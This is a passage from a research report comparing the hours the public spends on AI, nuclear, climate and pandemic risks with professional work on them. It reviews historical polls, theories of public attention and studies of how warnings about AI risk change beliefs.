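| 3,000 FTEs | 1.2 | 16 | 135 |
| 5,000 FTEs | 0.7 | 10 | 81 |

The public spends more total hours on these risks than the workforce does in every case except the one that combines the largest workforce with the lowest public estimate. The public's true lead is probably larger than the table shows, because the table counts workers worldwide but only the American public. If the world's nearly 6 billion adults averaged even one minute a year, their time would total nearly 100 million hours.

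Per person, however, workers spend far more time on these risks than the public does. A full-time worker spends 1,800 hours a year on AI risk and the average American adult spends a third of an hour, so the worker spends about 5,400 times as long. For all the risks together, the worker's 1,800 hours are about 1,000 times the average adult's 107 minutes. That ratio would be about 13,500 with the low estimate of public time and 120 with the high one. These ratios count the whole working year as time spent on the risk, although some of it goes to recruitment and administration.

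A total for all the risks is harder to calculate, because nobody knows the size of the workforce. In the middle case, American adults spend an estimated 476 million hours a year on these subjects, equal to the work of about 264,000 full-time workers. The low case equals about 20,000 workers, and the high case about 2.2 million.

The upper figures for people whose jobs target the worst outcomes add up to about 10,000: 5,000 for AI, 5,000 for extreme pandemics, and a few hundred for nuclear philanthropy and general research. That is below even the low case for the American public, so the public almost certainly spends more hours on these risks than the professionals do. Including 50,000 people in nuclear security would put the professionals ahead in the low case but far behind in the middle one.

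If jobs in renewable energy count, professionals spend more time on these risks than the public does. At 1,800 hours each, 16.2 million renewable energy workers would spend about 29 billion hours a year. Even if every adult in the world gave these risks as much time as the average American, the total would be only about 10 billion hours. The public therefore spends more time than professionals only if the count is limited to professionals who aim specifically at preventing a catastrophe.

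### Why the hours are not interchangeable

The public spends more hours in total, but that doesn't mean it does more to reduce the risks. Suppose a million people watch the same 12-minute video about AI. Together they spend 200,000 hours, as much as 111 researchers work in a year, but they all learn roughly the same things. The researchers would divide up the problem, and each could build on what the others had found. One might test whether a model hides its reasoning while another drafts rules for reporting accidents.

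Hours also build on one another when the same person spends them. A researcher in the third year of a project can use several thousand hours of earlier work, including failed experiments. Someone who spends 20 minutes a year on the subject, mostly on scattered news items, has probably forgotten much of what they learned the year before.

80,000 Hours once guessed that 10,000 talented young people could reduce existential risks by something like 1% by devoting their careers to it. A typical career is about 80,000 hours, so 10,000 careers would come to 800 million hours. At the middle estimate, American adults spend that many hours on these risks every 20 months. It would be very surprising if their reading, watching and worrying reduced the risks by 1% each time. The guess about careers may be far too optimistic, but it would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for an hour of the public's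 attention to reduce the risks as much as an hour of career work.

Even professional hours vary widely in value. A senior researcher who spends an hour a week advising each of five beginners may make all their work more useful, while an extra beginner with no adviser could spend months on a question that somebody has already answered. It is also hard to predict how many people it takes to solve a problem. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people, while Newton worked out the law of gravitation mostly alone.

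The public's time can achieve things that research can't. The 1,100 people in the AI safety field have at most 1,100 votes, and their research can't show a government that its citizens want a treaty. Public attention also brings people into the field, since nearly everyone who works in it must first have come across the subject as an ordinary reader or viewer. An hour of viewing could therefore be more valuable than it seems, even if it leads only one viewer in 100,000 into a research career.

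Using the middle figures, the public's hours on AI would do as much good in total as the field's if an average public hour did one forty-fifth as much good as a professional one. There is no good estimate of the real ratio. The 80,000 Hours video team's guesses differed a hundredfold even for the much easier comparison between watching a video and reading a website.

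## Did nuclear war, climate change and pandemics get more of people's attention?

Nuclear war and Covid-19 got far more of Americans' attention at their peaks than AI gets now. In November 1962, 31% named Cuba as the country's most important problem, and in April 2020, 45% named the coronavirus. Only 1% named technology in September 2026. Both peaks were brief. Climate change gets less attention than either did at its peak, and the typical American thinks about it only a few times a year.

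### Nuclear war

The United States and the Soviet Union came closest to nuclear war in October 1962, over Soviet missiles in Cuba. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) describes how Americans reacted, using Gallup polls and a study of two Illinois communities. Interviewers questioned residents of the two communities in spring 1962 and re-interviewed 547 of them between 27 October and 4 November.

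In the spring, 28% had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout during the previous week. During the Cuban missile crisis, 65% had, so roughly a third apparently did not think about the bomb that week. A quarter spent "a lot of time" talking about Cuba that week, about half spent some time, and another quarter spent hardly any. Relief after the two governments reached a deal on 28 October may have affected what people remembered.

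People who worried about Cuba seldom mentioned their own survival, which made up only 2% of all the worries people listed for that week. About 4% of people did anything to protect themselves. Fewer people thought about death during the crisis (29%) than in the spring (37%).

In Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem, the share of respondents naming Cuba rose from under 2% in August 1962 to 24% in late September. That was a month before President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had put long-range missiles there, but he had already warned about Soviet anti-aircraft missiles on the island, and news reports were describing a military build-up. The share peaked at 31% in November, stayed above 20% until March 1963, and fell to 3% by that September.

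Nuclear war had been on people's minds for years before the crisis. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that 64% of Americans listed war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem in 1959, but 16% did by 1965. Boyer cites two collections of polls for these figures, so a change in the question may explain part of the drop. Other evidence also points to a steep decline. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons after 1963, and the Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded in 1964 after only 25 turned up.

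International problems still made up more than half of Americans' answers in most of the 1965 polls that Smith compiled, presumably because of the war in Vietnam.

People can also give a danger a lot of attention without expecting it soon. In the three 1959 polls where Gallup asked, 19% to 31% of respondents expected another world war within five years, far fewer than the 64% who listed war as the most urgent problem.

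Public concern returned in the early 1980s. On 12 June 1982, between about 700,000 and a million people rallied for nuclear disarmament in New York. If each person spent four hours there, as assumed for the AI marchers, the total was 2.8 to 4 million hours. That is at least 140 times the estimated 19,000 hours spent on the AI marches, petitions and letters counted earlier.

Television took up far more of people's time than the rally. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, when ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. At two hours each, that is 200 million person-hours in one evening, though the true figure is lower because some viewers switched off early. By the middle estimate, American adults now spend 200 million hours on all existential and global catastrophic risks in about five months.

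Fiske reviewed dozens of studies of the film and found that people spent more time thinking about nuclear war afterwards, but that the increase faded after several weeks. People who had not watched the film also reported more such thoughts, which suggests that the publicity mattered at least as much as the film. Opinions on nuclear policy did not measurably change. Some viewers rang an anti-nuclear phone line or contacted campaign groups, mostly to ask for information, but the White House and Congress did not receive a large number of letters or calls. Powell, in a master's thesis on the period, concludes that the public did not see nuclear war as more imminent after the film and the first publicity about nuclear winter.

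Even in those years, most people seldom thought about nuclear war, a pattern Fiske examined again in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987). Anti-nuclear activists reported thinking about it for several minutes a day. Five minutes a day would be about 30 hours a year, or 17 times the middle estimate of the time the average American adult now gives to all these risks together.

Those studies relied mainly on direct questions about nuclear war. *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions* (Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick, 1986) is about using open questions to measure its salience.

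In 2016, the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how the public understands social issues, titled its report on nuclear risk *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era*. But *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a review of research since the Cold War, says that nuclear threats may have reached levels not seen since the worst periods of that conflict.

### Climate change

The best data on how often people think and talk about a catastrophic risk are about climate change. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,146 American adults on how often they think and talk about it.

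| How often | Think about global warming | Discuss it with family and friends |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 6% | 1% |
| A few times a week | 13% | 5% |
| A few times a month | 19% | 15% |
| A few times a year | 36% | 36% |
| Never | 27% | 44% |

The median person thinks about global warming a few times a year and discusses it about as often. In the same survey, 64% were at least somewhat worried about it, but 38% thought about it a few times a month or more. At least a quarter of adults are therefore worried about it but think about it no more than a few times a year.

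If "a few times" means three, the average adult thinks about the subject roughly 50 times a year and discusses it roughly 18 times. The 19% who think about it at least a few times a week account for more than four-fifths of the thoughts.

These answers also provide a check on the earlier estimate of 107 minutes a year, which allowed 24 minutes for thinking and talking about all the risks. If a thought lasts half a minute and a conversation two minutes (both guesses), climate change alone would take 61 minutes. Replacing the 24 minutes with 61 would raise the total to about 144, without counting thoughts or conversations about other risks. But some of that time must go to electric cars, energy bills or last week's heat rather than to a global catastrophe. The 24 minutes could still be right, but they now look more likely to be too low than too high.

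Attention to climate change has fallen in recent years. In April 2026, Leiserowitz and colleagues found that 39% of Americans heard about global warming in the media at least once a month, down from a peak of 57% earlier in the decade. The share who heard people they know talk about it that often fell from 25% to 17%. But the share who worry about it has barely changed, staying between about 61% and 70% over the last few years.

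The answer options also affect the results. In the April survey, which included "rarely" as an option, 35% of people said they never discussed global warming. Five months earlier, when the least frequent option above "never" was "a few times a year", 44% said they never did. This drop gives the false impression that conversation was increasing. The April wording goes back years, and by that measure the gap between people who rarely or never discuss the subject (69%) and those who do so occasionally or often (31%) was the widest since spring 2016.

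When Gallup asked people in 107 countries an open-ended question about their country's biggest problem in 2025, 3% in the typical country named the environment or climate change. Yet organisers estimated that about 4 million people worldwide joined the climate strikes on 20 September 2019, many of them schoolchildren.

### Pandemics

Covid-19 shows how much attention a catastrophe can get while it is happening. The table shows how many Americans named the coronavirus as the country's most important problem. The 2020 and 2021 figures come from Gallup (2021) and earlier Gallup reports, and the last figure comes from Political Wire's *Coronavirus Is No Longer a Top Issue for Americans* (2022).

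| Date | Named the coronavirus |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | 13% |
| April 2020 | 45% |
| March 2021 | 25% |
| April 2021 | 20% |
| May 2021 | 15% |
| June 2021 | 8% |
| Early 2022 | 3% |

The April 2020 figure is among the highest Gallup has recorded for any problem. Many states had told residents to stay at home, so the pandemic affected almost everything people did. More Americans died of Covid-19 each day in January 2021 than in April 2020, but fewer people named it the top problem. Attention seems to have peaked when the disruption was new and most severe.

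Mentions of the virus rose again in July 2020, almost entirely among Democrats, 38% of whom named it, according to Gallup (2020). In June 2021, 12% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans named it. Party loyalty evidently affects which problems people name, as well as how worried they say they are.

Many people still named Covid-19 as the most urgent *health* problem after they had stopped calling it the country's top problem. BenefitsPRO's *COVID remains top health care issue for many Americans* (2021) reports that 45% did so in November 2021, down from 69% a year earlier. On the health question, a disease doesn't compete with inflation, immigration or the government, so it can stay near the top for longer. According to Gallup, the share naming AIDS took more than a decade to fall from 62% in 1987 to 18% in 2000, and it has been no higher than 1% since 2009.

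All these figures measure attention to a disease that was already spreading, so they may be a poor measure of attention to the next pandemic, including an engineered one. In 2024, Britons still often mentioned pandemics when Elsey and Moss asked them about human extinction, but by September 2026 hardly any Americans named a disease as their country's top problem. People who have lived through a pandemic remember that one could happen, but apparently don't think about it much.

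### The issue-attention cycle

The American economist Anthony Downs offered a general explanation for such rises and falls. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public interest in most domestic problems follows a cycle of rising alarm and then growing boredom, which depends less on how bad the problem is than on how the media and the public respond to it. The cycle has five stages:

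1. **Pre-problem.** The problem exists, and some experts or campaigners are already alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Conditions are often worse at this stage than when people finally notice.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Often after a dramatic event, the public becomes alarmed and also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. **Realising the cost.** People gradually learn that a solution would need a lot of money and real sacrifices, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Cars, for example, cause smog but also get people to work.
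4. **Decline.** Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and push it out of their minds, and others get bored. A newer problem usually takes its place.
5. **Post-problem.** The subject gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals. But programmes and institutions set up during the surge usually carry on, and average attention stays higher than it was before the public discovered the problem.

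Downs expected this pattern mainly for problems that hurt a minority of people, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are.

Public attention to **nuclear weapons** clearly rose and fell, but probably not for the reason Downs gave. The Senate ratified a treaty banning most nuclear tests in September 1963, and newspapers and politicians greeted it with relief. Boyer argues that people then saw less danger, partly because relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were improving. Tests also moved underground, where television could not show them, while publicity about nuclear power improved the atom's image and nuclear strategy became too technical for most people to follow. In this account, the public lost interest because a solution seemed to be under way, rather than because it looked too expensive.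 Yet the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before.

The revival in the 1980s was also bigger than the model implies. About 5,000 people joined the march after a major rally in New York in May 1960, compared with at least 700,000 at the 1982 rally. Boyer describes several cycles of activism and passivity, which seems closer to what happened than a single surge with a long tail.

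**Covid-19** doesn't meet Downs's first condition, since the lockdowns disrupted most people's lives. Mentions fell in the first half of 2021 as vaccinations spread and states lifted restrictions. The simpler explanation for the fall is that the problem became less severe, though boredom may have played a part.

Attention to **climate change** since 2021 looks more like the decline that Downs described. The problem remains unsolved, and cutting emissions is costly for people who drive, fly or work in the oil industry. Worry has held steady while news coverage and conversation have declined. But no single event clearly set off the earlier rise, and the public has debated the subject for decades, so it is hard to say when one cycle ended and another began.

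The claim about institutions has some support. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tracked changes in US federal government organisations and found that activity peaked when public concern was greatest or immediately afterwards. Private groups can also outlast a surge of public concern or return with the next one. Physicians for Social Responsibility campaigned against nuclear testing around 1960 and was one of the groups that viewers contacted after watching *The Day After*.

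A weakness of the model is that it is hard to prove wrong. Downs allowed each stage to last any length of time and the final one to include new bursts of interest, so almost any rise and fall in attention can fit. The model is more useful as a warning not to treat a surge as permanent than for predicting how long one will last.

In September 2026, warnings from AI industry leaders filled the news, and volunteer sign-ups to PauseAI jumped. In Gallup's poll that month, 1% of Americans named technology as the country's top problem, but the poll is dated 1 September, which may have been too early to catch the wider public's reaction. A small group seems to have gone through something like Downs's alarmed discovery, but it is unclear how many other people did. There was little sign of the confidence in a quick solution that he described. Only a few months have passed, so it's too early to tell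 whether this was a brief peak or the start of a much larger rise.

### What brought the highest attention

Since 1960, the largest share of people to name any of these dangers unprompted was 45%, for the coronavirus, and this was a result of direct experience. Unlike with Covid-19, people would want to prevent AI catastrophe and nuclear war before anyone experienced them.

A specific event can greatly increase public concern even if it harms almost nobody at home. The political scientist John Mueller's *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* shows that concern about war rose with successive crises, including the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948, the outbreak of the Korean War in 1950 and the Berlin crisis of 1961. Each gave people a specific reason to think that war might come soon. Some AI incidents have been alarming, but so far none has made most people feel that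 they might be in immediate danger.

Organised movements are harder to assess, because they tend to grow when the public is already worried. Boyer believes that the campaign against nuclear testing increased opposition to the tests, but notes that opposition fell when relations with the Soviet Union worsened and rose when they improved. The 1982 rally took place when the public was already very worried about nuclear weapons, so it was probably both a result of that worry and a cause of more.

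Television reached by far the most people in a single evening, but *The Day After* kept viewers thinking about nuclear war for only a few weeks. Americans had few channels to choose from in 1983, so much of the country could watch the same film and talk about it the next day. Americans probably watched Netflix's *Don't Look Up* for about 120 million hours, more than half the total for *The Day After*, but they spread that time over four weeks.

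Comparing audience figures across media can therefore be misleading. Jacob Coxon's September 2026 post warning that AI could kill everyone had over 170 million views, more than the number of people who watched *The Day After*. Even if each view lasted 30 seconds, people spent about 1.4 million hours on the post, less than a hundredth of the time Americans spent watching the film.

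## Why do people who say they are worried give it so little time?

People probably give these risks little time mainly because one person's hour of study changes almost nothing, and more immediate subjects compete for that hour. Both reasons apply to climate change and nuclear war as well as to AI. Fear of death, a sense of powerlessness, weakly held beliefs and trust in specialists may also contribute, but researchers have seldom tested these explanations directly on existential risk.

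| Explanation | Why worried people spend little time | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rational ignorance and free riding | One person's effort can't repay its cost | People learn what reaches them anyway, or what helps their own household |
| Limited worry | A new worry pushes out an old one | Worry about one danger falls when another appears |
| Limited attention | Other subjects take up the time | Attention falls when another danger appears, but worry doesn't |
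| Avoidance | Thinking about death is unpleasant | The deadliest subjects put people off most |
| Powerlessness | Nothing seems likely to help | People do more once they see something that works |
| Weak belief | They never firmly believed in the danger | People with settled beliefs spend much more time |
| Delegation | Specialists are dealing with it | People who trust the specialists spend least time |

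### What is an hour of study worth?

In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Downs (1957) argued that most citizens have good reason to know little about politics. Learning about an issue takes time, even when the information is free. It benefits a voter only if it leads to a better vote and that vote decides the election, which almost never happens. Downs concluded that studying politics in order to vote well is a waste of time for most people, however much they would lose if the wrong party won.

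Downs allowed four exceptions. People may enjoy the subject, expect a very close election, want to persuade other voters, or want to lobby the government. Everyone also picks up some information without trying, from the car radio or small talk. The middle estimate of Americans' time fits this fairly well, since most of that time comes from following the general news.

A rough calculation shows how uneven the tradeoff is. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to spend an hour reading about the candidates' policies on catastrophic risk before a US presidential election.

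- Her hour costs $38, which was the average hourly wage in October 2026 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.
- The reading has a 1 in 10 chance of switching her vote to the better candidate. This is a guess.
- Her vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated this as the average for 2008.
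- The better candidate would cut every American's risk of dying in a catastrophe by one percentage point, which is a generous guess.
- That cut in her own risk is worth $142,000 to her. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) values preventing one death at $14.2 million in 2025, and 1% of that is $142,000.

If she considers only her own survival, the hour is worth:

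$142,000 × 1/10 × 1/60,000,000 = $0.00024

That is about a fortieth of a cent, and the hour costs roughly 160,000 times as much. Even in the four states where a vote mattered most, Gelman and colleagues put the chance of one vote deciding the election at about 1 in 10 million, which would make the hour worth a seventh of a cent.

If she values the survival of all 340 million Americans as highly as her own, the hour is worth about $80,000, more than 2,000 times its cost. She would break even if she valued each stranger's life at about 1/2,000 of her own. Even if the two guesses together made the $80,000 figure a thousand times too high, the hour would still be worth about $80.

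The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), argues that in a simple election that isn't a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the deciding vote can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. A larger electorate makes a deciding vote less likely, but the result also affects more people, so these two effects roughly cancel out.

Downs's argument therefore explains why a purely self-interested person wouldn't bother to become informed, but it doesn't justify that choice for someone who cares even slightly about strangers. She would need a different reason, such as that the candidates have identical policies, or that an hour's reading on a difficult subject is as likely to mislead her as to inform her.

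Downs also described the problem now called free riding. Everyone benefits from a well-informed electorate, even people who learn nothing, so each person is tempted to leave the learning to others. If everyone does that, nobody gets the benefit. The usual solution is to make everyone contribute, as taxes do.

A shared effort to reduce risk could be worthwhile even for selfish people. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to the person at risk. In most of the scenarios Jones considered, this justified spending at least 1% of US economic output a year on reducing risk from AI, even if future generations were given no value. That would be a little under $1,000 per American, or about three days' average pay.

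Free riding should be weaker when people keep the benefits of their own effort. This may be why far more Americans say they have a survival plan than go on marches. But few people did anything to protect themselves during the Cuban missile crisis, even though a shelter or a stock of food would have benefited their own families.

In a 2013 essay for Cato Unbound, the legal scholar Ilya Somin pointed out that Americans' political knowledge has stayed low even though education has improved and information has become easier to get. He considered this ignorance mostly rational. Under Downs's theory, easier access to information would make little difference, because a search engine saves some time but doesn't make anyone's vote more powerful.

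In *Ignorance, Yes. Rational, No* (Cato Unbound, 2013), the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman agreed that voters know little but disputed that their ignorance is rational. People can't choose ignorance for Downs's reason unless they know how little one vote matters. Someone who knew this might be expected to stay home on election day, yet huge numbers of people vote. Many people have probably never asked themselves whether an hour of reading about nuclear war would be worth it.

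### Is it worry that runs out, or attention?

According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people can only worry so much, so a new fear displaces an old one. Researchers first used it to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. It seemed to fit the 2008 recession, when concern about climate change declined.

Covid-19 was a much harder test, because a frightening new danger appeared almost everywhere at once. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during a fairly strict lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was about as serious as before. The exception was their rating of its seriousness for "you and your family", which fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. More people saw climate change (55%) than Covid-19 (33%)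 as the bigger threat to the future of the world.

Attention did fall. Evensen and colleagues also collected about 124 million UK tweets, and the share containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Some of these tweets used the word in other senses, such as the political climate, but they are unlikely to account for such a large drop.

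The British survey has two weaknesses. It measured how real and how serious climate change seemed to people, which isn't quite the same as how much they worried about it. Large climate protests and the Australian wildfires also took place in the 14 months between the interviews, and could have raised concern while the pandemic was lowering it.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. As people worried more about Covid-19 and paid more attention to it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. Sisco and colleagues concluded that attention may be limited, but found little evidence that worry is.

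A strong enough personal threat might still displace other worries. *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2022) tracked worry about climate change in a panel of 7,998 Norwegians from January 2020 to January 2021. Older people, for whom Covid-19 was most dangerous, became less worried about climate change, according to Science Norway's *Older people are less worried about climate change than before the pandemic*.

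Limited attention fits the main puzzle well, since it allows people to stay worried about something they rarely think about. It also fits the recent trend in the United States, where news coverage and conversation about climate change have declined while worry has held steady. But Americans watch hours of television a day and could easily find another minute for existential risk, so something else must explain why they prefer to watch television.

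### Death and powerlessness

The subject may be too unpleasant to think about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) applies terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death by playing them down, avoiding them or clinging more tightly to their existing beliefs. A warning that AI will kill everyone might therefore catch people's attention and then make them dismiss it. The paper suggests that people who work on AI safety are unusual in being able to hear such a message and act on it.

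They also admit that nobody has directly tested this theory on messages about AI. The indirect evidence is mixed. In Smith's study of the Cuban missile crisis, fewer people thought about death during the crisis than in the spring before it, which fits the theory, though they may have been busy following the news. But about 100 million Americans chose to watch the nuclear war film *The Day After*, which suggests that people don't always avoid the subject.

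Campaigners often meet resistance that looks like avoidance. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* describes people who respond with ridicule or denial, and others who keep quiet for fear of being laughed at. These observations are useful, but they come from campaigners, who may find "denial" a tempting explanation for anyone who remains unconvinced. Some of those people may have listened carefully and found the argument weak.

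PauseAI also describes people who accept that the danger is real but feel powerless, as if they had been diagnosed with untreatable cancer. They doubt that even a large movement would succeed, unlike free riders, who think enough people acting together could reduce the risk and hope others will do it.

If feeling powerless were the main thing stopping people, more of them should act when offered an easy and effective way to help. ControlAI's British mailing list has produced about one email to a politician for every five subscribers, which is a high rate for political action. But people who join such a list already want to act. The group's tools also save time, and even a free rider might be more willing to write an email that took only two minutes.

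Another possible obstacle is that the danger is hard to picture. Trippenbach and colleagues note that people engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. They argue that nuclear war was easier to imagine in 1983, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That may have helped *The Day After* find an audience, but being easy to imagine can't be enough to hold people's attention, since most people still seldom thought about nuclear war.

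### Weak belief

Some people who tell a pollster they are worried may be giving a pseudo-opinion, in which case there is no real worry to explain. Beliefs about AI seem easy to change. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median estimate of the risk among people at a Harvard talk rose from 50% before it to 70% after, with the largest changes among those who knew least about the subject.

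Weak belief could explain much of the gap between worry and attention for AI, but it is a poor explanation for climate change. People have had decades to make up their minds about climate change, and their answers barely changed during a pandemic, so their beliefs seem settled. Yet while most Americans say they are worried about climate change, the median person thinks about it only a few times a year.

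### Jobs, children and extinction

In a study published in November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October, using 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

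In this method, called maximum difference scaling, people choose between messages instead of rating each one. This avoids a common problem with ratings, where some people call everything "very important". Each respondent answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Each person therefore saw each message about three times on average, alongside different alternatives. A message scores above zero if people pick it as the most compelling more often than as the least compelling.

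Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while respondents more often picked those about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling. Existential risk had the lowest average score and ranked last or second-last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The three messages about children all did consistently well, so the result for that theme probably didn't depend on the wording of one message.

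The test has several limits:

- The scores are relative. One theme has to come last, even if every message would have moved people, or none of them would.
- Choosing a message in a survey isn't the same as signing a petition, and the researchers did not check what anyone did afterwards.
- Three messages can't represent a whole theme. A single message about a chatbot therapist pulled down the mental health average, which would otherwise have been about zero. Better wording might have helped existential risk in the same way.
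- All the respondents were American, and they took part almost a year before the industry warnings of September 2026.

The ranking still counts somewhat against a simple version of the avoidance explanation, because weapons of mass destruction also kill people, and messages about them did better than messages about inequality. In focus groups, people also kept returning to teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Death doesn't seem to put people off if they can picture how it happens and who dies, although thinking about the death of someone else's child is different from thinking about one's own death.

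Free riding can't explain the ranking by itself either. One signature is no more likely to change policy on jobs than on extinction, so someone comparing the likely benefits should favour the theme with more at stake. People who put extinction last may not really believe in the risk, may find it too distant, or may not be comparing benefits at all.

But a personal stake doesn't guarantee political action. In the same focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw losing them as a political matter. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. A worker could spend many hours worrying about AI and retraining because of it without ever writing to a politician.

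### Leaving it to specialists

Perhaps people give these risks little time because little is the right amount. Airline passengers care a great deal about surviving the flight, but hardly any of them study engine maintenance. They leave safety to engineers, pilots and regulators, and flying is very safe as a result. If passengers each spent an hour a week reading about metal fatigue, the planes would be no safer.

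The same argument applies to bridges, medicines, drinking water and the banking system. Nobody has time to study every danger that could kill them, and a society can deal with far more dangers if it divides up the work. On this view, someone who tells a pollster that she is very concerned about AI and then goes back to her own work is being consistent, because she is telling the people in charge to deal with it.

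Specialists in planetary defence, for example, have made Americans safer, though most Americans presumably spent almost no time on the subject. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) describes how Congress ordered NASA in 2005 to find at least 90% of the near-Earth objects measuring 140 metres or more. In 2022, a NASA mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid.

But Congress largely failed to fund the asteroid search at first, and serious work on deflection began only in 2015. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60% of Americans gave asteroid defence the highest priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't work on it. Yet Chevalier estimates that US spending on this work implied a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the benchmark Jones suggests for such decisions. The estimate rests on a guess that the work has permanently halved the risk, and the implied value would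 be higher if it has done less.

Chevalier suggests that the public may put little pressure on politicians because people find it hard to judge very unlikely dangers. This difficulty is a problem whenever people leave such dangers to others to manage. Passengers can rely on aviation specialists partly because crashes are visible, so investigators find the cause, regulators change the rules, and careless airlines lose customers. Nobody could learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone, so the public could go on trusting a failing system until it was too late.

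Specialists also need someone to give them money and authority. A researcher may know which safety test an AI company should run, but only a government can require it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public doesn't consider an issue important, politicians listen mainly to well-connected interests such as the technology lobby. Downs similarly concluded that a government listens most to people who feel strongly enough about a policy to base their vote on it alone. A few companies with a strong interest in a policy may therefore have more influence than millions of people who are mildly concerned about it.

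Delegation also requires some trust, and many people don't trust AI developers. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, 42% believed that developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% believed that they do. People who distrust developers could still trust governments or independent scientists to keep the companies in check. If they don't, trust can't explain why they leave AI safety to the companies.

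Delegating to specialists is a good reason for most people not to learn the technical details of AI safety. It is a much weaker reason to ignore whether those specialists have enough money, independence and legal power to do their jobs. The public can support them by voting or by backing a campaign that someone else runs, and neither takes many hours.

### Telling the explanations apart

The evidence from Covid-19 counts against limited worry as a general explanation, and the evidence on climate change counts against weak belief. Free riding, powerlessness and delegation are much harder to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour. For example, a free rider, someone who feels powerless and someone who trusts the experts might each spend ten minutes a year reading headlines about AI.

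A survey could start to separate pessimists, people who delegate and free riders by asking whether enough people acting together could reduce the risk, and whether competent people are already dealing with it. A pessimist would say no to the first question, and someone who delegates would say yes to the second. A free rider would say yes to the first but could give either answer to the second. Researchers would also need to record how much time the same people spend on the subject, since people may invent a respectable reason for something they have never thought about.

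## Does spending time on it change what people believe or do?

Reading a few headlines or listening to one talk can make people rate AI as more dangerous, usually by a small amount. Longer study doesn't reliably have the same effect. Belgians who spent three weekends discussing AI ended up less worried about it, and forecasters who debated the risks for months barely changed their estimates. Researchers have seldom checked whether such changes lasted or whether anyone acted on them.

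### A few minutes of reading or watching

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this question, three online studies with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024. Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts on a single topic, which was AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

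People who read the warnings about humanity rated AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe. The difference was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one person in four raising their rating by a point and the rest not changing theirs. On a ten-point scale, the third study found a difference of 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

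Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this. In their second study, people who had read warnings about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the larger third study did not replicate this result. Even after reading about extinction, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

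Because participants were randomly assigned what to read, the differences must come from the headlines and not from the kind of person who chooses to read them. But the article reports no follow-up, so it is unclear how long the effect lasted.

The Existential Risk Observatory found much bigger changes, but with a weaker design. In April 2023, it showed each of seven news items about AI risk to a different group of 50 Americans and asked them the same questions before and after. The share who moved AI up their list of likely causes of extinction, or added it, ranged from about 30% for two Fox News items to 52% for one from The Economist. Average estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item.

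The study had no control group. Participants named likely causes of extinction, watched a video about AI, and then answered the same question again, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers were looking for. AI was also fresh in their minds. Some of the change is therefore probably an effect of the test itself.

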